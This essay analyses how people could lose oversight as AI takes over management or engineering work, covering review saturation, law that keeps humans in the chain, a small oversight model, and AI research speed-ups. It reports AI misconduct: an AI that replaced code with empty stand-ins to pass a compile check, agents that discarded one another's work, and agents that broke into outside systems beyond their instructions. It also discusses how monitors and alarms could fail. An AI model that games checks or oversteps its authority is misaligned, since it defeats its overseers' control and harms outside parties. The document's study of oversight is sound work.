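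Critch's other reply was that alignment comes in degrees. He thought it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The same arithmetic applies to check-ins. Suppose the board would endorse each of the software's decisions with 99.99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it would endorse every decision is 99.9% over a week of seven decisions, but 37% over 10,000 decisions without a check-in.

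One bad decision in 10,000 would be a far better record than any human chief executive has, but the errors matter much more if they all lean the same way and nobody corrects them. Critch argues that they would lean the same way, because automated companies can strike bargains more easily over simple aims such as production than over complicated ones such as safeguarding human values. Each round of deals would therefore move all the companies a little in the same direction.

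Christiano accepted that alignment could be described in degrees, but he objected that the systems in the story could serve their own shareholders much better and had the information to recognize this. He considered a system that still failed to do so very far from aligned. Critch later partly agreed. He described the web as a whole as misaligned with human culture, but each part as aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it keep operating. He added that much depended on how low a bar people set for allowing this.

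Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of check-in. If one team could do a proper check-in in a couple of days, it would be natural to see the system as starting only slightly off course, as Critch did. If a check-in took a large fraction of the work of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still become too slow to be practical.

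If Critch is right, decent software that companies would be pleased to buy is enough to start the management-first route, and the remedy is agreements between boards or rules that bind them all. On Christiano's view, the route is dangerous because the software is misaligned, and the remedy is better alignment research. But he did not expect the market to supply it, because for many uses people would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do a good job, please the board and pass the best audits that people can follow. So on either view, directors' satisfaction with the software is little evidence that the route is safe.

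### What the board can still see

At the last stage, the directors depend on reports from the system they are supposed to supervise. That system makes the decisions, selects the figures that describe them, and has replaced most of the managers a worried director could have called. In version 1a, outside auditors can already no longer trace ordinary payments.

People could lose oversight even if the reports they received contained no false statements. Aghion and Tirole modeled when a subordinate volunteers what he knows to a superior who can overrule him. In their basic model, he shares his information only if β is greater than the probability that he is informed, where β is the benefit he can expect when she gets her way, as a fraction of what he gains from getting his own. A subordinate who is informed half the time shares what he knows if β is above 0.5, while one who is informed 95% of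 the time does so only if β is above 0.95. The more often he is informed, the more closely his interests have to match hers before he shares what he knows.

This applies to software only if the software behaves as though it would gain from getting its way, which a plain reporting tool doesn't. A system might come to behave like this if its training rewarded profitable decisions and directors sometimes blocked those decisions. The companies in Critch's story get their objectives from roughly that kind of training. Directors could protect themselves by paying for a separate source of information, such as an outside auditor who talks to staff and suppliers, but they would have the least reason to do so when the company seemed to be doing well.

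### Laws that keep a person in the chain

Company law blocks the last formal step, which would be to replace the board of directors with AI. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) points out that Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The model statute on which many other states base their company law also requires directors to be individuals. It allows shareholders to abolish the board if they all agree, but the shareholders then control the company themselves.

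Fagan thinks that American law probably forbids entities with no human managers, and that the most likely gap is the limited liability company, a more flexible form of business. A founder could set one up, sign an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software specifies, and then withdraw. A uniform law dissolves such a company after 90 consecutive days without members, but Fagan thinks the operating agreement can override this rule.

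People could lose control of the economy as Critch describes without any company using the loophole. In his story the boards are still sitting when it happens, so every company in the web could obey Delaware's rule to the end. The rule protects only formal authority, which boards can keep even as the management-first route removes their real authority.

Labour law applies lower in the company, where software directs workers. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers businesses such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, only a human may decide to end a worker's contract or suspend their account. Platforms must also have enough competent staff to oversee their automated systems, with the power to override them, and may not dismiss or punish those staff for using that power.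 California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone has a similar aim.

The European protection for people who override the software is an unusually well-targeted safeguard. A company with figures like those from the hiring study has a motive to get rid of its most independent-minded managers, and the directive bars platforms from doing so. Such rules also work like the fine in the two-board example, because a company's rivals in the same market face the same delay.

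Rules about dismissal and suspended accounts don't cover decisions about what to buy, what to build and whom to trade with, and a web of automated companies would grow out of those decisions. A human signature can also become a formality. Someone who has to confirm 100 dismissals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, working from a file that the software prepared.

Rules that don't exist yet can also slow automation at a company that plans ahead. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include a score for regulatory exposure, which covers the cost of bringing people back if a later law demands human review. In their example, a British loan-approval role scores about 0.85, over the limit of 0.70, so the software does the work and a person supervises it. Another role scores 0.62, so the firm may automate it now. But they assume the score rises by 0.05 a year, reaching 0.77 in three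 years, when the firm has to review the decision.

Their protocol also shows how much people trust a legally required human to provide oversight. It raises a warning when software handles at least 80% of a process, measured by working time, unless a regulation requires a person at some step. In their example of a five-step loan process, full automation triggers the warning. If the law requires a person to supervise the underwriting, the automated share is still 80%, but the legal requirement prevents a warning. This part of the protocol doesn't check whether the supervisor has the time or information to disagree with the software.

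### Will directors' oversight wear away anyway?

Fagan expects these brakes to weaken as machines improve. Directors of American companies have a duty to monitor, and a large company should at least have a legal compliance programme. He gives the example of a firm that prepares tax returns with an algorithm that periodically reads the tax code and updates its own advice. The board has to decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates. Once the algorithm is better than the specialists, he argues, the directors could meet their duty by making sure that it stays better, perhaps just by checking that somebody has installed the latest version. He compares this to accountants, who are not expected to check a pocket calculator's sums by hand. The law already lets directors rely in good faith on honest subordinates, and he would extend this to algorithms.

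He applies the argument to monitoring too, so human oversight lasts only as long as people are at least competitive with AI at overseeing. Some companies are already experimenting with AI oversight, and he cites a large holding company in the United Arab Emirates that uses AI to observe its board. He says the erosion of human oversight is a matter of time.

Fagan qualifies this forecast himself. He writes that no corporation today operates without managers' discretion, because circumstances change in ways nobody can compute in advance, and he expects companies to start by spinning off the parts that run on fixed rules. Other lawyers see the duty differently, and he cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher for the view that a board that delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it.

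The calculator is also a poor comparison for a chief executive, because anyone can check a sum and everyone agrees on what a right answer is. Fagan's test is whether the machine is more capable than the people it replaces. In the authority model, that corresponds to s, the chance that the assistant is informed. The test doesn't measure α, the degree to which the assistant's proposals suit the people it works for. A system that was very good at pursuing something slightly different from what the shareholders wanted would pass easily. To test for that, a company needs directors who have their own idea of what the company should be doing and enough independent information to see when it is doing something else.

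## How would people lose oversight if engineering were automated first?

In the engineering-first version of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the loss of oversight starts with engineers, who hand their work to coding assistants until nobody at the company can explain how its systems work. Managers keep their own understanding of the business until late in the process. People lose formal authority much later, if at all.

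People can't make good use of an off switch if they can't tell when to press it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by twenty researchers in fields from computer science to law. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so.

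### When output outgrows review

Software teams usually check one another's work through pull requests. An engineer submits a set of changes, and a colleague reads them and comments or approves them for merging into the product's code. A coding assistant speeds up the writing but not the colleague's reading.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

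Not all of that increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they linked a gain of about 1.46 times to AI use. Most of it built up gradually as people used the tools more. Using two stricter methods, they estimated an average effect of adoption of only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they stress that developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools.

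A public target also gives people a reason to cheat, for example by splitting their work into smaller requests. But the median request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased more than routine maintenance did. The researchers could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

The company struggled to keep up with reviews as pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled, and AI reviewers took on most of the extra work. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The next table converts these shares into rough counts, taking the early-2025 volume as 100 and assuming that the starting shares apply to that period.

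| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed and commented on more requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while approving twice as many without commenting. Tired reviewers would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers who sensibly skimmed changes that an AI had already passed, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

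The company kept pace mainly by letting work bypass the slow review queue. Among requests that a person reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge.

None of this visibly damaged the product. The share of requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers whose AI-written code had just merged were busier afterwards, but no more likely to be fixing bugs than adding features. He and colleagues treat these as coarse signals. A high merge rate means less once reviewers have become lenient, and developers only undo a faulty change if someone notices the fault. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and the study had no way to detect a loss of that.

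He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" rather than an industry average. The company was young, enthusiastic about AI, and set no spending limits on the tools, so if large gains were possible anywhere, they should have appeared there. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The upper envelope applies only to output and sets no limit on how much oversight a company can lose. A firm with older code and fewer experienced reviewers might gain less and still fall further behind on review.

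### How oversight saturates

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of AI agents can fail. (An agent here is a language model that plans, acts and adjusts to the results in a loop.) Oversight saturates when changes arrive faster than people can examine them, so people must either leave some unread or spend less time on each.

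Suppose that ten engineers each have ten hours a week for reviewing, and a proper review takes half an hour. They can handle 200 changes a week. If the company's software starts to produce 800 a week, they can review a quarter of them properly or spend seven and a half minutes on each. If the company then decides that it needs only five engineers because AI writes the code, each change gets less than four minutes. He et al. didn't see this loss of reviewers, as the number of reviewers at their company grew. In the engineering-first story, though, the reviewers lose their jobs.

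Reading a sample of changes helps more than these figures suggest when the same fault recurs. Engineers who read a random 5% of changes have a 5% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once, but a 92% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs in 50 changes. Sampling can therefore reveal a coding assistant's repeated mistakes, but it will usually miss a single serious one.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

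In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes an extreme case. He used AI to move all of Bun, the popular set of tools he created for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He estimated that the job would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. With about 50 automated workflows, it took 11 days. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and he works there and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

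The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. A careful reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours to read that many. At that rate, Sumner could have read less than 7% of it in 11 eight-hour days, even if he had done nothing else. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and 195 such reviewers would be needed to keep up. The new version was longer than the old one, with more than a million added lines.

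Sumner didn't try to read everything. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from the old language into the new one, and he read the resulting guide himself. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code compiled at the end, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a program that runs. Most of the 11 days therefore went on checking and repair.

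Much of the checking was automatic. The Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun, and it reported about 16,000 problems for Claude to work through. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks, could run unchanged on the new version because they were written in TypeScript. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and the tests eventually passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports.

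A person still caught problems that the automatic checks would have missed. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the code compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compile without errors. While watching a small part of the output, Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments explaining workarounds. He corrected the process by telling the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

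The port suits this kind of oversight because the old program already showed what the new one should do and the tests existed before the AI started. Sumner also had Claude keep the new code close in structure to the old, so that his team could still maintain it. Reading only 7% of the lines therefore doesn't mean understanding only 7% of the program. An entirely new system lacks these advantages. If a company asked a coding assistant for software to negotiate with its suppliers, somebody would have to decide what counted as a good negotiation before anyone could test for it.

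### Approving what nobody understands

Someone can approve a change without being able to explain it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

Bodkin and colleagues quote staff at the AI laboratories, where AI already writes most new code. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that AI models drive. An Anthropic employee described having days when everything breaks and not knowing why. These remarks come from a few people, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal. They also found that in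 leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew, and far fewer per line on code from automated accounts. That is consistent with declining attention, though reviewers also have less to say about code that is correct or repetitive.

Large organisations have never needed one person to understand everything. Engineers have long used libraries they didn't write, and hardly anyone reads the instructions a compiler produces. But with ordinary software, someone once understood each part, and a colleague could usually find that person or at least their notes. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same standard to AI-written work. They want at least one responsible person to understand each key aspect of a project, but they don't ask one engineer to answer for all of it.

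Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it, makes oversight hard to maintain. A reviewer who has approved 200 good changes in a row has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more carefully and showed less of this bias. Putting a name on each approval may not be enough, because the silent approvals in He and colleagues' study also had names on them.

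Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which an independent examiner picks a piece of work, and the people responsible for it, including its reviewers, explain its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, without help from AI. If they can't, development of that piece stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for assuring the safety of the most advanced AI that imposes such a condition.

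### When AI writes the tests and the alarms

If people can't read all the code, software could read it for them. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on AI-written software, argues that a machine that writes code should also review it, so that people see only code that has passed the most demanding check a machine can make. This would save people from wasting time on simple errors, but would leave them with the faults the machine had missed.

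Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same faults. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. If two reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would both miss only 4%. But if no copy of the model can recognise half of the missed faults, or 10% of the total, two reviewers both miss about 11%, and a hundred reviewers still all miss at least 10%. Sumner gave his reviewing copies a separate context and different instructions, which probably reduced the overlap. They caught several serious memory bugs in code that had compiled without errors, but we can't learn from his account how many faults they all missed.

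The same dependence can spread to the tests. When AI writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding of what people wanted can appear in both, and the tests will pass. People would next lose oversight of monitoring, the software that watches a running system and raises alarms. Bodkin and colleagues cite a description by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, of a stage that Anthropic is working towards. Hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people set the general aims and step in only when something looks exceptional. People would then depend on alarms to know when to step in. If the agents also write and adjust the alarms, people may not be able to tell whether a lack of alarms means that nothing has gone wrong or that the monitoring missed a problem.

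A company can test for loss of oversight. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and others to direct an AI system to sabotage some research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. A company that couldn't catch sabotage it had arranged itself would learn something useful and lose little. Bodkin and colleagues object that the exercise mostly tests the automated overseers and is a weaker test of whether the people understand their work.

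### Engineers who can no longer check

An engineer who stops writing code gradually becomes worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about automation in general in 1983, and Bodkin and colleagues apply it to AI research. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly faster.

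That study looked at people learning a skill, so it doesn't show how quickly an engineer with twenty years' experience loses one. Nobody has yet followed experienced engineers for long enough to find out. The danger for the next generation seems clearer. Senior reviewers normally start as junior engineers who write code for years, so a company that automates the junior work may later have nobody to promote.

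Lost skill weakens sampling in particular. The engineers who read 5% of changes had a 92% chance of seeing a fault that occurred 50 times. If they recognised the fault only half the times they saw it, their chance of catching it would fall to 72%. If they recognised it one time in ten, it would fall to 22%. A company that counted reviews would record no change, because the engineers would still be reading as much as before. An audit in which people had to explain the code might reveal the problem.

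### Managers in charge of systems that nobody can explain

By this stage the human managers still choose which products to build and which customers to pursue. They would normally ask an engineer whether the products are safe to sell, but the engineer now asks a coding assistant and passes on the answer. The managers therefore have much less control over the technical information behind their decisions than over the decisions themselves.

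Managers might respond by getting closer to the code. In a study by He and colleagues, managers increased their pull requests by about 86% after taking up AI, far more than ordinary engineers did, though from a low starting point. The researchers suggest that AI let managers who had drifted away from programming return to it. This could give them a better feel for the product, but it could also give them confidence in code they asked for and never read.

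People can still read the instructions. Coding assistants take these in plain language, so a director needs no technical training to read them. If the company's negotiation software was told to get the lowest price, she can ask why nobody mentioned the supplier's safety record. But the instructions don't show her what the software actually does. Sumner's request that the code should compile was clear, but the empty functions satisfied it.

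Reid and colleagues explain why negotiation is a harder case than programming. Agents do well at software because a program can check the results and errors show up quickly. They struggle where no such check exists, as in law, or in long-term planning, where early mistakes compound and nobody can be certain what the best plan was. The engineering-first route starts where automatic checking works best, then uses the resulting software to move into fields where checking works badly. A company could reasonably learn to trust its automated checks in the first period and keep trusting them in the second.

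When the manager-assistant arrives in the engineering-first route, the managers are the last people left who could object, and they have to judge the new system from the outside, by what it recommends and whether profits rise. In the management-first route, engineers might at least have told a worried board how the company's software worked. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who watch a system's behaviour over time, and compliance officers who enforce rules. An engineering-first company would probably lose the first group early and keep the compliance officers longest, but they would be inspecting records that the software had written.

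### What slows this route

Software has unusually good safeguards, which engineers built to catch their own mistakes. Tests can run every time someone changes the code. Version control records every change, so a team can find when a fault entered the code and go back to an earlier version. The Bun port produced 6,502 such records in 11 days. But agents can undermine these safeguards. Early in the port, several copies of Claude used version-control commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands.

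Rolling back works best on code that hasn't yet affected anything outside the company. Deals that negotiation software has already made are as hard to undo here as in the management-first route. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if anyone finds a flaw built into a trained AI model, the company may have to retrain the model. Reid and colleagues add that a company directly controls only its own agents. Once other firms' agents are involved, as they are in most dealings within a production web, fixing a failure takes agreement between organisations.

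Managers can also limit the flow of code to what people can review. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. A manager who can't read the code can still cap spending on AI tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Unlike a volunteer project, though, a business may not feel able to slow down if its rivals haven't capped their spending.

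The clearest evidence that people can still stop automated work comes from the AI laboratories, where AI now does much of the engineering. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that agents had gone beyond their instructions and broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported another training pause in September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped some outside evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

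The managers at both companies could halt the work, and did, but they were slower to notice that they needed to. In OpenAI's most serious case, the company under attack disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Halting was also easier for the laboratories than it would be for most businesses. They could stop training new models and keep selling the existing ones, while a manufacturer whose software ran its factories would have to stop the factories.

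Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change didn't prevent the pauses later that year, but those were partial and short. No company has a significant lead in a close race, so if every laboratory adopted this rule, none would have to pause.

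A pause of a few weeks may be long enough for people to tighten an agent's permissions, but it is much too short for them to regain a lost understanding of the code. At 400 lines an hour, one engineer working full time would need about 33 weeks just to read a program the size of Bun, assuming the coding assistants wrote nothing new in the meantime.

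## Which route would take oversight away faster?

Nobody has measured which route would be faster. No company has completed either one, and Critch gives no timetable for either main story. A small model can still show what the answer depends on, but all of its inputs are invented, so the percentages below illustrate an argument and are not predictions.

### A model with three quantities

Suppose that software can reliably check a share t of a company's AI work, as a test suite checks a program, and that people review as much of the work as they have time for. V is the volume of AI work each month, and R is the volume that people can review properly in a month. The share of the work under effective oversight is then

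E = t + (1 − t) × min(1, R/V).

The expression min(1, R/V) is the share of the remaining work that people can check, capped at 100%. If software can check half the work and people have time for a quarter of the rest, E is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 63%.

Suppose both routes begin with R = V, so people can review everything, and R stays fixed for two years. In the engineering-first route, the volume of AI engineering doubles every four months, and software can check 80% of it. In the management-first route, the volume of AI decisions doubles every twelve months, but software can check 10% of them.

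| Month | Volume of engineering work | Oversight of engineering | Volume of management decisions | Oversight of management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% | 1.3 | 81% |
| 12 | 8 | 83% | 2 | 55% |
| 24 | 64 | 80% | 4 | 33% |

Management work loses more oversight than engineering work, although its volume grows far more slowly. By month 24, people can read less than 2% of the engineering work, but automatic checks still cover 80% of it. Oversight of management work can fall to 10% before it reaches a floor.

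The ranking at month 24 reverses if software can check less than about 31% of the engineering work. If it can check between 31% and 70%, people have less oversight of engineering than of management at first and more later. At 50%, for example, the switch comes after eleven months. Oversight of fast-growing work drops quickly as the work uses up people's time, then levels off at whatever level the checks support, while oversight of decisions that software can't check keeps falling.

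The formula assumes that reviewers choose work at random, including work that software has already checked. If they reviewed only unchecked work, the month-24 figures would barely change, to 82% for engineering and 35% for management. The early months would change much more, because people and software together would check all the engineering work for about nine months, but all the management decisions for less than two.

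### Why engineering is easier to check

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calls a field highly verifiable when machines can generate unlimited practice problems and tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming qualify. Naam argues that verifiability is why AI becomes superhuman in some fields first. It also determines how well a company can check AI's work in those fields, so high growth and a high t are likely to occur together, as they do in the engineering column.

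Business decisions mostly lack these properties. A company that turns down a supplier, for example, never finds out what would have happened if it had accepted. Some management work, such as staff rosters and stock levels, is easier to check, so 10% may be too low for a company whose managers do mostly routine work. If software could check half the decisions, oversight of management after two years would be about 63% instead of 33%, still below engineering's 80%.

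Engineering's advantage depends on people being able to trust the checks. When AI writes both the program and its tests, both can reflect the same misunderstanding, and then the 80% measures only whether the program and its tests are consistent. Under a strict rule that a check counts towards people's oversight only if a person has confirmed that it tests for the right thing, the ranking would reverse once AI had written about 61% of the checks without that confirmation. A company might not notice, because the number of passing tests would keep rising.

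Checking tests usually takes less time than reading the code they cover. An engineer with ten hours a week for review might therefore protect oversight better by spending most of that time on what the tests require.

### When software sets the review budget

The model holds R fixed, but in the management-first route the software under review may set how much time people have to review it. A management assistant plans workloads and recommends where to save money. Reviews cost money and delay deals, so an assistant trained to find profitable decisions could recommend cutting them even if it had no aim of escaping supervision. If review time halved every year, oversight of management after two years would be about 16%, half the figure in the table. Directors can also cut review time themselves by dropping their check-ins.

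People could also raise R, which works well in management. Slightly more than three times as much review time by month 24 would bring oversight of management up to engineering's 80%. A board that spent ten hours a month on reviews would need about 31. The same increase in engineering would raise oversight there by less than one percentage point, because the volume has grown 64-fold. Better tests, by contrast, mainly protect oversight of engineering.

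In the engineering-first route, human managers still set the review budget for most of the story. They can also reduce V by limiting how much code the AI writes.

### When AI engineers speed up the next tool

The model also leaves out an effect that counts against the engineering-first route. AI that does engineering can help build better AI, including the manager-assistant that later takes over the business decisions. Version 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the only one of Critch's stories with a calendar, includes such a step. Its automated organisations start as bargaining software, but around day 90 many of them launch their own AI research programmes, which add software development to their abilities.

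Suppose that at the old pace a manager-assistant would arrive 24 months after the coding assistant, and that the number of decisions made by AI would then double every 12 months, as before. AI engineers might shorten only the wait for the manager-assistant, or they might also shorten the time companies take to hand decisions over to it. Both cases appear below.

| Speed-up from AI engineers | Manager-assistant arrives | Oversight of management at month 24, if companies also adopt it faster | Oversight of management at month 24, if companies adopt it at the old pace |
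|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.4 times | Month 17 | 62% | 71% |
| 2 times | Month 12 | 33% | 55% |
| 3 times | Month 8 | 16% | 46% |

The management-first route also reaches 33% by month 24. Doubling the speed of both invention and adoption is therefore enough for the engineering-first route to catch up, and by then people have also lost a fifth of their oversight of engineering. If only invention speeds up, the engineering-first route doesn't catch up within the two years, however fast the research goes.

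### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so a model that overrated AI's contributions would have inflated the share. Even an accurate share wouldn't measure how much Claude sped up the work, because people might have finished the projects it led just as quickly. Naam adds that in the same data AI completed none of the work entirely on its own.

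Anthropic's early estimates of the speed-up from AI were cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant gain but put it below twofold. A private version gave a central estimate of just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

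METR read the report as part of an 11-week assessment, during which it also examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

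The twofold figure is the best available, but it is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and at that value the engineering-first route in the table above stays well behind. METR also conceded that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

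Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have been commercially damaging and shown other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

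The most important limit on METR's finding for comparing the two routes is that the index covers tasks with easily verified answers, where engineering already had the advantage. A company could double its progress on such tasks without getting a manager-assistant any sooner, if business judgement doesn't improve at the same rate.

### Ten times faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have much more than doubled the speed of Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each had supplied half, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total from two units (one plus one) to four (one plus three).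 Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so doubling or tripling that rate would require them to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, but calls this very uncertain.

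Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate a few months earlier with an older model. METR had good reason to treat these polls as very weak evidence. In an early-2025 experiment, it had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In an update, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less. METR thought the true gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from its experiment.

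Another clue is that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

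A tenfold gain for researchers can go with only a twofold gain in progress. If so, much of the extra effort is lost before it reaches a new model, let alone a steel company's management software.

### Does the loop feed itself?

Naam doubts that the speed-up would compound, as some people expect it to, with each better model making its successor arrive sooner. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A loop sustains itself only when each round of improvement is at least as large as the one before. If each round were instead a tenth to a fifth as large, which is one way to picture Naam's estimate, all the later rounds together would add only 11% to 25% to the first round's gain, however long the process ran.

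Naam relies partly on OpenAI's internal figures from September 2026. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. They could handle tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate, and did no better in July than on average over the first seven months of the year. Longer tasks needed more help, and Help Net Security reported in September that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

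These figures are good evidence that AI couldn't yet run a research project alone, but they do little to show that it wasn't speeding up the work. If an agent does most of a six-hour job and a person spends ten minutes correcting it, the job counts as needing help, even though the person saved hours. METR heard at Anthropic that the acceleration came mainly from this kind of assistance. OpenAI's figures also come from a different company and different tasks.

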